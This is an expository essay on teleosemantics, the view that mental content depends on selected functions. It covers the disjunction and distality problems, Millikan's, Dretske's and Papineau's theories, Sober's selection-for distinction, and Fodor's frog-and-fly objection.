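# Whether selection can ground intentional content, in organisms and in artificial systems

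## What a theory of content has to explain

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how thoughts, perceptions and other inner states come to be about things. On these theories, what a state is about depends on the function of the state or of the mechanism that makes or uses it. Most defenders explain a thing's function, or what it is for, by its past, above all by natural selection or a similar process such as learning. Philosophers have applied the idea to animals and people since the 1970s, and more recently to neural networks. Much of its appeal comes from the trouble simpler theories have explaining mistakes.

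Joan looks out of her window on a dark night and sees a small fox by the fence. Seeing it makes her believe that there is a cat by the fence. Unlike the fence, her belief is about something. It is about a cat, rather than a dog, the weather, or the pattern of light in her eye, and it is false.

Philosophers call what a state represents its content. A belief's content determines when the belief is correct, and a desire's content determines when the desire is satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), which uses nearly the same example, separates the question of why a state has any content from the question of why it has its particular content, and notes that the debate has mostly been about the second. A theory has to explain error to answer either question. The belief that there is a cat must be false if no cat is there, so a theory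 that doesn't allow Joan to be mistaken has also got her belief's content wrong.

The technical word for aboutness is intentionality. Franz Brentano revived the term from medieval philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, where he wrote that every mental phenomenon has a "direction toward an object". When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we desire, we desire something. An intentional state is a state with this direction, such as a belief, a desire or a perception. Intending to do something is only one such state, so its link with intentionality is slight. Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality* that "aboutness" is only a first approximation, because the name "Zeus" has intentionality although there is no Zeus for it to be about.

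Brentano held that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing physical does. Both claims are open to challenge, since it is not obvious what an itch is about, and a map or a fuel gauge is about something without being a mental state. The second claim has had the more lasting influence, because anyone who thinks that minds are part of the physical world has to answer it by saying which physical facts make Joan's state a belief about a cat.

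### The crude causal theory and the disjunction problem

Causes are the natural place to look for what determines a representation's content. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. The older idea, that a representation resembles what it represents, cannot explain why the photograph represents only Judy. It also cannot explain why a portrait represents its sitter but not the reverse, since each resembles the other.

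The simplest causal theory available is the crude causal theory, on which a type of inner state R means a kind of thing F if and only if every R is caused by an F. On this theory, Joan's cat-beliefs mean *cat* because cats cause them.

The fox has caused an R, so cats do not cause every R, and by the theory's own condition R does not mean *cat*. Every cause of R is a cat or a fox, so R means *cat or fox*. Since there is a cat or a fox by the fence, Joan's belief turns out to be true.

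The same thing happens with any other mistake. If a cushion causes R in Joan next week, the content of R expands to include cushions, and she is right again. This is the disjunction problem ("cat or fox" is a disjunction), which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. His *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) presents the underlying difficulty in a general form. If a state gets its truth condition from its cause, then the cause must have occurred, since merely possible events cause nothing. But if the cause occurred, the truth condition holds, so the state cannot be false.

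Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, raises two objections to the reply that foxes should not count because they are an unreliable cause of cat-beliefs. First, if the light, distance and angle are specified in enough detail, the fox is a perfectly reliable cause in those circumstances. Second, some mistakes are systematic. A person who always takes shrews for mice has a mouse-state that shrews reliably cause, but is still mistaken every time.

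Probabilities allow a more careful version of the reply. Suppose that cats by the fence put Joan into R on 90 occasions out of 100, foxes do so on 10 out of 100, and the two animals visit equally often. If R means whatever is most probable given R, "cat" can never be a better candidate than "cat or fox", because a disjunction is never less probable than one of its parts. But a theory could instead say that R means whichever condition makes R most probable. A cat gives R a probability of 0.9, while a cat or fox gives it only 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. On this theory R means *cat* rather than *cat or fox*, so Joan is in error when a fox puts her into R.

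This version has a different defect. A cat puts Joan into R only by producing a pattern on her retina, and cats sometimes fail to produce it. The pattern therefore makes R more probable than the cat does, so the theory implies that R is a belief about Joan's own eye. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call this the distality problem, the problem of identifying the right link in a causal chain. The disjunction problem is that of identifying the right thing at a single link. They examined eight theories that use only causes and probabilities, and 240 hybrids of them. Some solved the disjunction problem and some solved the distality problem, but none solved both. This is a good reason to think that a theory of content needs more than correlation, though it doesn't prove that no theory of this kind could solve both.

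Fodor later proposed that the missing ingredient was a dependence between causal links. Foxes cause cat-beliefs only because cats do, since foxes trigger the state by looking like cats, but cats would still trigger it if foxes didn't. Cummins, who makes the point with mice and shrews, doubts that this asymmetry is real. To conclude that foxes would stop triggering the belief if cats did, one has to imagine that looking like a cat no longer triggers it. To conclude that cats would continue if foxes stopped, one has to imagine instead that foxes no longer look like cats. If one treats the two cases alike, for example by imagining that a disease disfigures all the cats, foxes still trigger the belief. Cummins concedes that he has no decisive argument against using a different rule for each case, but he objects that a condition doctored in this way no longer explains why the state means *cat*.

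The disjunction problem also arises when no one has made an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describe someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought and the person made no mistake, yet the thought is about dogs, not questions.

### Intentional and intensional

Joan could have corrected her mistake by looking more closely, because cats and foxes are different animals. The problem is harder when two properties are coextensive, meaning that exactly the same things have them in a given environment. The standard example, which Speaks adapts from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is the pair "cordate" (a creature with a heart) and "renate" (a creature with kidneys). Every cordate is a renate and every renate is a cordate, yet calling Dolly the sheep a cordate means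 something different from calling her a renate. Since no cordate lacks kidneys, we can never use such a creature to test which of the two properties an inner state is about. Much of the later argument over teleosemantics concerns cases of this kind, the best known being a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, which are flies where it lives.

Part of a sentence is an intensional context (with an "s", unlike "intentional") if swapping terms that apply to the same things can change whether the sentence is true. Belief reports are intensional in this sense. Suppose Joan believes that the animal by her fence is a cat, but it is actually the fox that dug up her neighbour's bulbs. Swapping the descriptions gives "Joan believes that the fox that dug up her neighbour's bulbs is a cat", which is false on the ordinary reading because she has no such absurd thought.

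The same swap in a plain report of a cause leaves the report true. If the animal by the fence caused Joan's belief, and that animal is the fox that dug up the neighbour's bulbs, then the fox that dug up the neighbour's bulbs caused her belief. Any other correct description of the animal would do as well. Similarly, if a creature with a heart frightens a rabbit, a creature with kidneys frightens it too. This is awkward for a causal theory of content, because beliefs draw finer distinctions than plain causal reports do.

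Intensional contexts are not a sign of minds. Speaks gives an example of a report of aboutness that is not intensional: "The thick blue line on my map represents the St. Joseph River" stays true under any other name for the river. He also gives an intensional example that does not involve thought or meaning. Mammals have a greater chance of heart failure than flatworms because they are cordates (creatures with hearts), but not because they are renates (creatures with kidneys). The terms are not interchangeable after "because", since the explanation depends on which property made the difference. This is encouraging for teleosemantics, since an account of what something is for explains why it is there, and explanations can distinguish properties that plain causal reports do not, though how finely they can do so is a separate question.

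### Original and derived intentionality

The map and the fuel gauge have derived intentionality, which means they are about things because of a user, a designer or an interpreter. The needle stands for the level of petrol because engineers built the gauge to show it and drivers read it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that the sign "%" means *percent*, and a red octagon at a junction means *stop*, by collective arrangement. Original intentionality is aboutness that a state has in its own right. Brentano's second claim is compatible with the fuel gauge if we revise it to the claim that only mental states have *original* intentionality.

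A well-developed account of derived meaning goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. On his view, what a speaker means by a word depends on the effect she intends it to have on her audience when they recognise that intention. This account has considerable merit for words, but it cannot explain aboutness in general, because it explains the content of words by the content of intentions and doesn't explain how intentions get their content. If another mind had to assign Joan's belief its content, we would still need to explain how the thought that mind used to do so got its own content.

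Fodor turned this into a rule for theories of content. A theory must at least provide a statement of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where C contains no words for meaning, belief, purpose in someone's mind or anything else of that family. He summarized the rule in a 1987 book as "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." Boghossian objects that the rule itself needs an argument, because mere reflection on the idea of an intentional property does not show that it must rest on physical ones. Speaks notes that philosophers disagree about what to conclude if every attempt to meet the rule fails. Some would conclude that beliefs, like witches and phlogiston, do not exist, while others would accept aboutness as a real feature of the world that has no further analysis. For those who accept the rule, anyone who built a genuinely thinking robot would have to give some of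 its parts underived content by purely physical means, according to the encyclopedia's entry on causal theories.

The rule is easy to break without noticing. Fred Dretske, whose work of the early 1980s was Fodor's main target, proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period, while a teacher makes sure that only the right things trigger it. If Joan learns R from cats alone, R means *cat*, whatever triggers it afterwards. Fodor replied that a fox in poor light would also have triggered R during the lessons if one had appeared, so Joan had learned a response to cats or foxes all along. One could answer that the teacher would have corrected her, but then the teacher's intention to reward cats and not foxes fixes the content, so the explanation relies on a mind.

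Appeals to normal conditions have the same weakness. A thermometer with air in its tube gives the wrong temperature, and nobody infers that its column stands for temperature-or-air-in-the-tube. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket also varies a little with the warmth of the air and of the body. But the coin isn't for measuring anything, so there is no fact about whether it records the air temperature with distortion from body heat, or the reverse. The thermometer's purpose settles which conditions count as normal for it, and it has that purpose because people intended it to measure temperature.

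The remaining option is that some things are for something although nobody intended them for it. In 1984 Fodor, later a fierce opponent of teleosemantics, was inclined to accept this. He imagined that tree rings were a calendar kept by Mother Nature. A ring she added in error would still stand for a year, because it was *supposed* to do what the other rings do, and "it's the intensionality of 'supposed to' that's doing all the work." Biologists actually speak of organs in this way. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function. Teleosemantics applies to beliefs the same distinction between what a thing is supposed to do and what it does. If something in Joan has the function of registering cats, and a fox sets it off, she has mistaken the fox for a cat. Defenders of teleosemantics say that such functions come from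 selection. A thing's selected function is the effect for which selection kept things of that type.

Problems with the proposal were apparent early. Fodor worried that, on this view, a belief-forming mechanism at work in normal circumstances could produce only truths, so every false belief would need an abnormal origin. Nothing is wrong in Joan's head, so her error would have to be attributed to the dark. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, credits the approach with an advantage over its naturalistic rivals in explaining error, but notes a controversial consequence, that what an organism is thinking now depends in part on its history. An engineer can say that she meant the gauge to show petrol, and a teacher can say that she meant cats. It is an open question whether a history of selection, which involves no intentions, can also determine what something is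 supposed to represent.

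## The first theories built on selected functions, 1973 to 1991

### Explaining functions by history

A theory that derives content from functions has to explain functions without mentioning anyone's intentions. Most later work on this goes back to the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 article "Functions". Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise that doctors find useful, but only pumping is the heart's function. Wright explained the difference by proposing that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a noise. Amundson and Lauder, in *Function without purpose*, credit Wright with showing that this view is attractive because anyone who knows a trait's function knows part of why the trait exists.

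The biologists G. C. Williams and Francisco Ayala had hinted at the idea by 1970, and Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, found it in three of the French philosopher's papers from the beginning of the twentieth century. But in *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credited Wright's article with changing the direction of the debate. He saw much of the next twenty years' work as refining it, though he added that several of the people doing this work rejected that description.

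Ruth Millikan denied in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that her analysis overlapped with Wright's at all. She objected to his use of the word "because". Wright refused to read "hearts are there because they pump" as a claim about what hearts did in the past, so what hearts do now has to explain why they are there now, and he never explained how it could. Millikan uses "because" in an ordinary historical sense. Joan has a heart because her ancestors' hearts pumped, which kept them alive long enough to pass on the genes for making hearts.

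Millikan calls a selected function a "proper function" and defines it, roughly, in two clauses. The first says that if an item exists today as a copy of earlier items because they performed some task, then that task is its proper function. Hearts and instincts come under this clause. The second says that if a mechanism has the function of doing F, and normally does F by producing something, then the product also has the function of doing F. Millikan calls this a derived proper function. Since the product need not be a copy of anything, an entirely new item can have a function.

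Wright and others objected to any account that brings in evolution. William Harvey announced the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, when nobody knew about natural selection, so he can't have been talking about selection when he used the word "function". Millikan replied that she was not describing what people have in mind when they use the word. Her definition is meant to be like "water is H2O", which chemists discovered thousands of years after people began talking competently about water. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Karen Neander defended the same historical account but thought it was a mistake to defend it by rejecting conceptual analysis.

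Neander also gave the definition that later writers most often quote. On this definition, an item in an organism has the function of doing whatever items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused the genes behind the item to be selected. (Inclusive fitness is success in passing on genes, including by helping relatives pass on theirs.) In *Etiological theories*, Buller compares this with a similar statement by Millikan and takes both to require that the effect helped the ancestors and that selection resulted from that help. The first requirement matters because some genes spread without helping the organism, such as genes in mice that get into more than their share of the sperm but don't benefit the mouse.

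To apply the definition to Joan's heart, we look at her ancestors' hearts. They pumped blood, thumped, added weight and took up room in the chest. Only the pumping helped her ancestors survive and reproduce, and it is why genes for building hearts spread and persisted. So the function of Joan's heart is to pump, whether or not it can. If disease stops it from pumping, it still has the same ancestry and therefore the same function, so it is malfunctioning.

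An account that looks only at what a thing is now disposed to do has trouble explaining how the thing can have a function it can't perform. In the best-known account of this kind, which Robert Cummins published in 1975, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. Biologists do explain organs in this way, and defenders of the historical account accept the practice. But Cummins accepted that whatever functions as a pump must be capable of pumping, so on his account a heart that can't pump no longer has that function. His account arguably also implies that clouds have the function of making rain, because they contribute to the water cycle by doing so. Millikan agrees that clouds function *as* rain-makers, but they aren't *for* anything, and a cloud that produces no rain isn't defective.

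The fact that typical hearts pump is not enough to explain why a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Millikan asks what puts the diseased heart in the same category as the typical ones if it can't do what defines the category. Similarity is not enough, since a piece of driftwood can look very much like an oar. Some traits may also fail to perform their function in most cases. Perhaps most mating displays attract no mate, but attracting one is still what they are for.

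Describing a disposition also involves assuming normal conditions, which caused trouble for causal theories of content. A mouse is disposed to run from cats, but not under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, and we want to say that those conditions aren't normal for a mouse. If "normal" means average, however, throwing all the other mice into outer space would change what is normal for a mouse called Amos, since mice there are mainly disposed to explode. If it means ideal, normal conditions for Amos include a world with no cats. Millikan concludes that "normal" has to mean something like the conditions in which the dispositions of mice actually helped them survive, which are a matter of historical fact.

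Some supporters of Cummins's approach reply that biology does not need a notion of malfunction, and other philosophers treat malfunction as whatever is statistically unusual. Either answer might satisfy a biologist, but neither is much help in using functions to explain error. The first removes the distinction between functioning and malfunctioning that the explanation relies on, and the second gives the wrong result wherever mistakes are common.

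Philosophers often call selected functions "normative". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of teleosemantics usually mean only that a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Mosquito saliva, for example, has the function of stopping blood from clotting. If one mosquito's saliva doesn't do this, the saliva is defective, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do anything about it, or that it would be good if the saliva worked. Saying that the saliva is supposed to stop clotting only states a fact about what saliva was selected for in the past. A theory that relies only on this kind of norm therefore doesn't have to derive an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume warned against. Whether such a limited norm is enough to explain what is wrong with a false belief depends on the details of each theory.

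### Dretske: states with the function of indicating

*Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) lists the first works to develop the approach: a 1984 book by Millikan, 1984 pieces by Fodor and Papineau, a book by Papineau, and two works by Dretske from 1986 and 1988. *Naturalistic representation* (Devitt, 1991), a review of a book by Papineau, sorts theories of representation by whether they appeal to historical causes, reliable causes or purposes. Dretske combined reliable causes with purposes, so his theory is the closest to the causal theories that had trouble explaining error.

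He began with a relation he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C when C actually holds and, given R, the probability of C is one:

R indicates C if and only if C obtains and P(C | R) = 1, provided that certain background conditions hold.

For a fuel gauge, the background conditions would include sound wiring and a float that isn't stuck. Indication is a much stronger relation than ordinary correlation, and it can't be false. If the needle points to "half full" while the tank is empty, it indicates nothing about the petrol.

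Dretske explained error by adding functions to indication. On his theory, a state represents the condition it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that condition.

Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", an example that owed nothing to human designers, and he found one in ocean bacteria that cannot live with much oxygen. These bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. The field lines slope, and swimming along them directs the bacteria towards the mud (*Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria*, Scientific American, 1981). In the northern hemisphere, bacteria that swim north along the lines also swim down, away from the oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upwards and die. This looks very much like a natural mistake. As Feser (2010) explains the reasoning,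 the bacterium's state means that oxygen-free water lies in a certain direction, and it still means this when the magnet has disoriented the bacterium and there is no such water there.

But Dretske himself saw the problem that we can describe the magnetosomes' function in two ways. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, the bar magnet causes an error. If it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, there is no error, because the magnet changes that direction and the magnetosomes follow it, and the bacterium is just unlucky to be near a magnet. The history of selection seems to fit both descriptions, because the magnetosomes led earlier bacteria to oxygen-free water by lining up with magnetic north.

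A 1980 paper by Blakemore, Frankel and Kalmijn discusses south-seeking bacteria in the southern hemisphere, where magnetic field lines slope down towards the south. I doubt that this settles the matter, even though mud is what the two kinds of bacteria have in common. The two populations have separate histories, so someone could say that selection gave one the function of indicating north and the other the function of indicating south.

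This is the distality problem again, now with functions in place of probabilities. It matters even if we don't care much whether a bacterium represents anything, because it also affects Joan. If selection favoured registering cats, it also favoured registering the patterns they produce on her retina. Giving the creature a second detector doesn't remove the problem. If bacteria could also find the mud by sensing dim light, their state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light", and the bar magnet would still produce no error.

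Dretske replied in 1986 that determinate content requires learning. Suppose a rat has a state that sends it to the trough, and that at first only the smell of food triggers this state. The rat then learns that a buzzer goes with food, and later that a lamp does. Before it learned about the lamp, the state might have been supposed to indicate "smell or buzzer". That list has now grown to "smell, buzzer or lamp", and it will grow again when the rat learns another sign. Food is the only candidate that stays the same throughout. If the rat can learn any number of new signs, there is no fixed list of nearby stimuli for the state to indicate.

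It is not clear that this reply works. At any moment the rat has learned only so many signs, and a critic can say that the state indicates that list now and will indicate a longer one when the rat learns more. Dretske needs a reason to prefer a content that stays the same as the rat learns, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports continuing disagreement over whether learning solves the problem. The reply also implies that an animal born with a working sense of sight could not misperceive anything until it had learned something.

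By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, while keeping it for the kind of content that explains behaviour. In Stephen Stich's outline of the account, an inner state C already indicates some condition F but doesn't yet cause any movement. Through conditioning, C comes to cause a movement M because it indicates F. Indicating F is now C's function, so C represents F, and since C also helps to shape behaviour, Dretske counts it as a belief or at least a "proto-belief". Similarly, a thermostat's metal strip already bends with the temperature, and an engineer connects it to the boiler for that reason. In the animal, conditioning makes the connection.

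That account of how an indicator acquires its function is appealing, but it leaves open the old problem of whether innate perceptual states represent their near or distant causes. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that the attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but in a way that points towards a better theory. Part of the difficulty is that indication requires a sign to guarantee what it signifies. Few signs in an animal's life ever did so, and selection doesn't require it.

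### Millikan: what the user of a representation needs

Millikan asked what the magnetosomes do for the bacterium. They lead it away from oxygen, and pointing north is useful to it only for that reason. Delancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, concludes that their content is something like "this way is away from the poisonous oxygen". On this account, a bacterium that follows a bar magnet to its death is in error, even if it has never learned anything.

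This answer rests on a general theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in two parts. The first is that every representation stands between a producer, which is supposed to make it, and one or more consumers, which are supposed to respond to it. Natural selection or learning has fitted producer and consumer to each other. They can be separate animals or parts of the same animal. In a frog, for example, the visual system produces a signal and the prey-catching system responds by shooting out the tongue.

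When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The beaver that splashes is the producer and the ones that dive are the consumers, so the two roles belong to separate animals. To find out what the splash represents, we first ask what the consumers' response is for. Beavers dive when they hear a splash because doing so helped their ancestors escape danger. We then ask how past splashes had to correspond to the world for diving to help in this way. There had to be danger at about the place and time of the splash, because otherwise the beavers wasted energy by diving.

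The second part of the theory is that representations belong to systems, and that a mapping rule connects each member of a system with a state of the world. For beavers, the rule maps each splash onto danger at the place and time of the splash. The content of a splash is whatever the rule pairs it with, and the splash is false if there is no danger there at that time.

Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital letter, for the way consumers performed their functions on the occasions that explain why such consumers still exist. The term is not statistical. Suppose a dive uses 1 unit of a beaver's energy, diving in time saves it 100, and only one splash in twenty comes with real danger. Over twenty splashes, a beaver that always dives uses 20 units and saves 100, so selection will favour diving even though nineteen of the splashes are false. The content is determined by the one true splash because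 it explains why beavers have the habit.

On Dretske's definition those splashes would not indicate danger, because the probability of danger given a splash is only 0.05. Papineau makes a similar point with sperm. Nearly all of them die without fertilising an egg, but nobody infers that their function is to die. Millikan's theory has an advantage over Dretske's here, since animals that face deadly predators can often tolerate many false alarms.

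The honey bee's waggle dance has a richer mapping rule. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and repeatedly runs in a straight line while waggling its body. The length and direction of the run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, and other bees use the dance to find it. Suppose each second of waggling stands for one kilometre. A two-second run then represents nectar two kilometres away in the direction given by the angle of the run. If the nectar is only one kilometre away, the dance is false, and bees that follow it will fly past the flowers.

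A bee might well dance at an angle and length that no bee has combined before. Selection cannot have favoured that very dance, but the dance still has a content, because the rule that explains the success of earlier bees applies to it too. The mechanism that produces dances has the function of sending bees to nectar, and each new dance inherits that function as a derived proper function. The history of successful flights is also needed, because it picks out one rule from the countless ways of pairing dances with places.

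A first objection to Millikan is that if content is whatever the consumer needed, a beaver's splash might seem to represent water and gravity as well as danger. Diving saved a beaver only if there was water to dive into and gravity to keep the water in the pond, just as flying to nectar required air. Several interpreters reply on Millikan's behalf that a representation's content includes only the conditions specific to it. Danger qualifies because its presence Normally varied with splashing, while water and gravity were there whether or not a beaver splashed.

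The reply works well for conditions that are always present, but less well for ones that come and go. Bees gained nothing from nectar that was poisoned or had a hungry bird beside it, so perhaps a dance represents nectar that is free of poison, nearby birds, and everything else that could go wrong. (Neander made this objection in 1995 with the example of a frog and an infected fly.) Millikan answered that a representation could have such a detailed content only if its producer had the function of making states that map onto that content. The producer would have to be sensitive to signs of poison and birds, and it isn't.

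That seems the right answer about the bees, but it changes the theory. Looking at the consumer was attractive because the consumer's needs alone seemed to fix the content, whatever the producer could detect. If the producer's sensitivity also limits the content, the bacterium's case looks less settled, because its magnets are not sensitive to oxygen either. Millikan would say that magnetic north normally carries information about where the oxygen-free water is, and that this is enough. She also denies that she ever meant to leave the producer out, though much of her early writing gives that impression.

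### Papineau: desires first, then beliefs

A bee's dance has a fairly fixed effect on the bees that follow it, but what people do with a belief depends on what they want. If Joan believes there is a cat by the fence, she might go outside with a saucer of milk or a bucket of water. So it is hard to say what response the belief is for, and David Papineau, in work from 1984 to 1993, started with desires instead.

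On his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a desire is satisfied by "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". Selection favoured the desire, or the ability to form desires of that type, because it produced that effect. This may be natural selection among our ancestors or learning from rewards in one person's life. We have hunger because it led our ancestors to eat, so it is a desire for food.

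A belief's truth condition is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. Suppose Joan is hungry and one of her beliefs makes her go to the fridge. Going there will get her food if there is food in the fridge, so she believes that there is food in the fridge. If her flatmate has eaten everything, the condition isn't met, the trip doesn't satisfy her desire, and her belief is false.

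The account of desire needs care because a desire has a series of useful effects. Joan's hunger moves her legs, gets food into her mouth and nutrients into her blood, and in the long run helps her to survive. It isn't obvious which of these she wants. Papineau's later answer uses the idea of a specific function, the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to have when we treat it as a single component of a larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump, not to circulate oxygen, because a failure to circulate oxygen may be the lungs' fault. Similarly, a desire for water has performed its specific function once water is in the body, even if a damaged stomach then makes the water useless. This rules out the remote effects, but it is controversial whether it leaves only one candidate.

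Other desires appear to have no such history. John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, but none of his ancestors benefited from doing that. Someone can want sunny weather even though wanting it has never made the sun come out. Papineau could reply that such desires combine concepts that got their contents in simpler beliefs and desires, as a new sentence combines old words. That is plausible in outline, and he says something similar about beliefs, but it leaves much unexplained about how concepts acquire contents they can carry into new combinations.

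The main difficulty for Papineau's account of belief is that nobody acts on a single belief. Joan goes to the kitchen because she believes that there is food in the fridge and that the fridge is in the kitchen. Papineau therefore applies the formula to sets of beliefs and compares the sets. Joan's two beliefs together guarantee success if there is food in a fridge in the kitchen. If she had thought that the fridge was in the garage, she would have gone there, and would have succeeded if there was food in a fridge in the garage. Both conditions include food in the fridge, so that is what the belief shared by the two sets contributes.

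Even so, the truth of all her beliefs does not guarantee that she will eat, because the kitchen floor might give way. She probably has no belief about the strength of the floor, and certainly none about the force of gravity or the amount of oxygen in the room. If we add these conditions to the content of her belief, then her belief that there is food in the fridge is false whenever the floor is rotten, which is absurd. If we leave them out, the truth condition no longer guarantees success. Papineau's account must therefore change, but later philosophers disagree about how. A natural suggestion is to count only success in the circumstances in which such beliefs succeeded in the past. That would make his theory more like Millikan's, since past circumstances would determine which background conditions we can take for granted.

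An action can also succeed when the belief behind it is false. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way and quenches its thirst. Papineau replies that the belief did not perform its specific function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water *in the stream*. Similarly, an insect's camouflage might save it by delighting a child whose laughter frightens off a bird, but that is not the camouflage's function. The reply is convincing, provided that we can identify the belief's specific function without already knowing its content.

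The theory in this form applies only to creatures that have desires. In the 1990s Papineau doubted whether simpler creatures' representations had determinate contents, so on his view there might have been no answer to whether a bacterium represents north or oxygen-free water. By 2016 he had adopted a more general account in terms of producers and consumers of representations, with beliefs and desires as a special case. On that account, a representation's content is the condition that ensures that the behaviour it prompts will achieve the specific end of the system it belongs to. For the bacterium, that condition is the presence of oxygen-free water.

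## The frog, the fly and properties that always occur together, 1984 to 1995

Dretske, Millikan and Papineau all make content depend on what selection favoured, so their theories can settle what a state is about only if the facts about selection are precise enough. In 1990 Fodor, who had by then turned against the approach, used the example of a frog that snaps at flies to argue that these facts are not precise enough. The most common reply uses a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew in 1984.

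### Sober's sorting toy

Sober took his example from his young son's toy, in a passage that the blog Hodges' Model (2017) quotes. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of plastic discs. Each disc has round holes, which are biggest in the top disc and smallest in the bottom one. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and all the balls of one size happen to be the same colour. Shaking the cylinder leaves the smallest balls, which are black, at the bottom and the next smallest, which are pink, one level up.

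The black balls that the toy selected were also the small balls, and they got through the holes because they were small. A large black ball would have stayed near the top, while a small pink one would have dropped to the bottom. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* black balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* small balls only.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines "selection of" and "selection for" in living things. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it are on average fitter than those without it. There is selection for a trait if having it *causes* organisms to survive and reproduce better. Thick fur makes a polar bear's coat both warm and heavy. If thick-coated bears left more cubs than thin-coated bears because their coats were warmer, there was selection of both warm and heavy coats, but selection for only warm ones. The weight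 was a free rider, a trait that spread only because it accompanied the one that helped. Traits can also spread together because one gene affects both, an effect called pleiotropy. *From Toys to Games* uses Sober's toy to explain how selection may still favour only one of them.

This seems to be exactly what teleosemantics needs. Selection for a property is selection because of that property, so "selection for" is an intensional context, and there can be selection for one of two coextensive properties and not the other. Even Fodor, who later attacked the theory of natural selection, conceded that there is a fact about which property a toy like this selects for.

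### Fodor's objection

The frog became a standard example after a 1959 paper by Lettvin and colleagues, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". It shoots out its tongue at more or less anything small, dark and moving that passes at the right distance and speed, whether this is a fly or a pellet that someone has thrown. Philosophers usually pretend that frogs eat only flies, which isn't true but makes the example simpler. Fodor's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, has roughly these steps:

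1. Suppose that where frogs evolved, all the flies were small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things were flies.
2. Then every ancestral frog that snapped at a fly snapped at a small, dark, moving thing, and the reverse.
3. So snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things were equally adaptive.
4. So we can say with equal justice that the function of the frog's detector is to detect flies, or that its function is to detect small, dark, moving things.
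5. If the content of the frog's state comes from that function, we can describe the content either way too.
6. But if the content depends on how we choose to describe the function, it depends on us, and the theory hasn't explained it in purely physical terms.

Dretske's bacterium raised a similar difficulty about which link in a causal chain a state represents. In the frog's case, the two properties belong to the same object, so picking the right link doesn't settle which property the frog's state represents. A closer look could have corrected Joan's mistake about the fox, but it wouldn't help here, because everything in Fodor's pond has both properties or neither.

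It might seem not to matter which description we choose, since they fit all the same things. But they no longer fit the same things once someone brings in a pellet. Suppose that something makes the frog's detector fire, and compare three candidates for what the resulting state means:

| What the frog snaps at | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | true | true | true |
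| A pellet | false | false | true |
| A small, dark, edible beetle | false | true | true |
| A fly with no nourishment in it | true | false | true |
| An experimenter's hand | false | false | false |

A healthy frog in Fodor's pond meets only the first case, where the candidates agree. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the state means *fly*, but if it means *small, dark, moving thing*, the frog is right about the pellet and merely unlucky that the pellet is indigestible. Explaining error was the main attraction of using functions, so a theory that can't determine whether the frog is mistaken has a serious problem.

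The third candidate still allows some error. A frog with certain kinds of brain damage will snap at a hand, which is neither small nor dark, and on all three readings it is then mistaken. But it would be surprising if only unhealthy frogs could make mistakes.

### The target-of-selection argument

The obvious reply is to test the frog in the way that Sober tested the balls, by separating the two properties in imagination. In 1995 two critics, Goode and Griffiths, called this the target-of-selection argument. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, found that most philosophers in the tradition had used some form of it, often without saying so. It rests on a pair of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different:

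- If small, dark, moving things had been pellets instead of flies, frogs would not have evolved the detector.
- If flies had looked different, say like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles.

On this view, frogs are connected more robustly to flies than to dark specks. Detecting small, dark, moving things is only how frogs detect flies, so the frog's state means *fly* and the frog is wrong about the pellet.

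The argument is appealing and was supposed to identify a single content, but it is hard to know where to stop applying it, and it has produced three. Kim Sterelny used it in 1990 to conclude that the frog's state means *fly*. Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro took it one step further, arguing that if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved a detector for whatever was food, so the state means *food*. Carolyn Price arrived at something like *nutritious fly*. She officially rejects the argument, but Artiga thinks she uses it implicitly.

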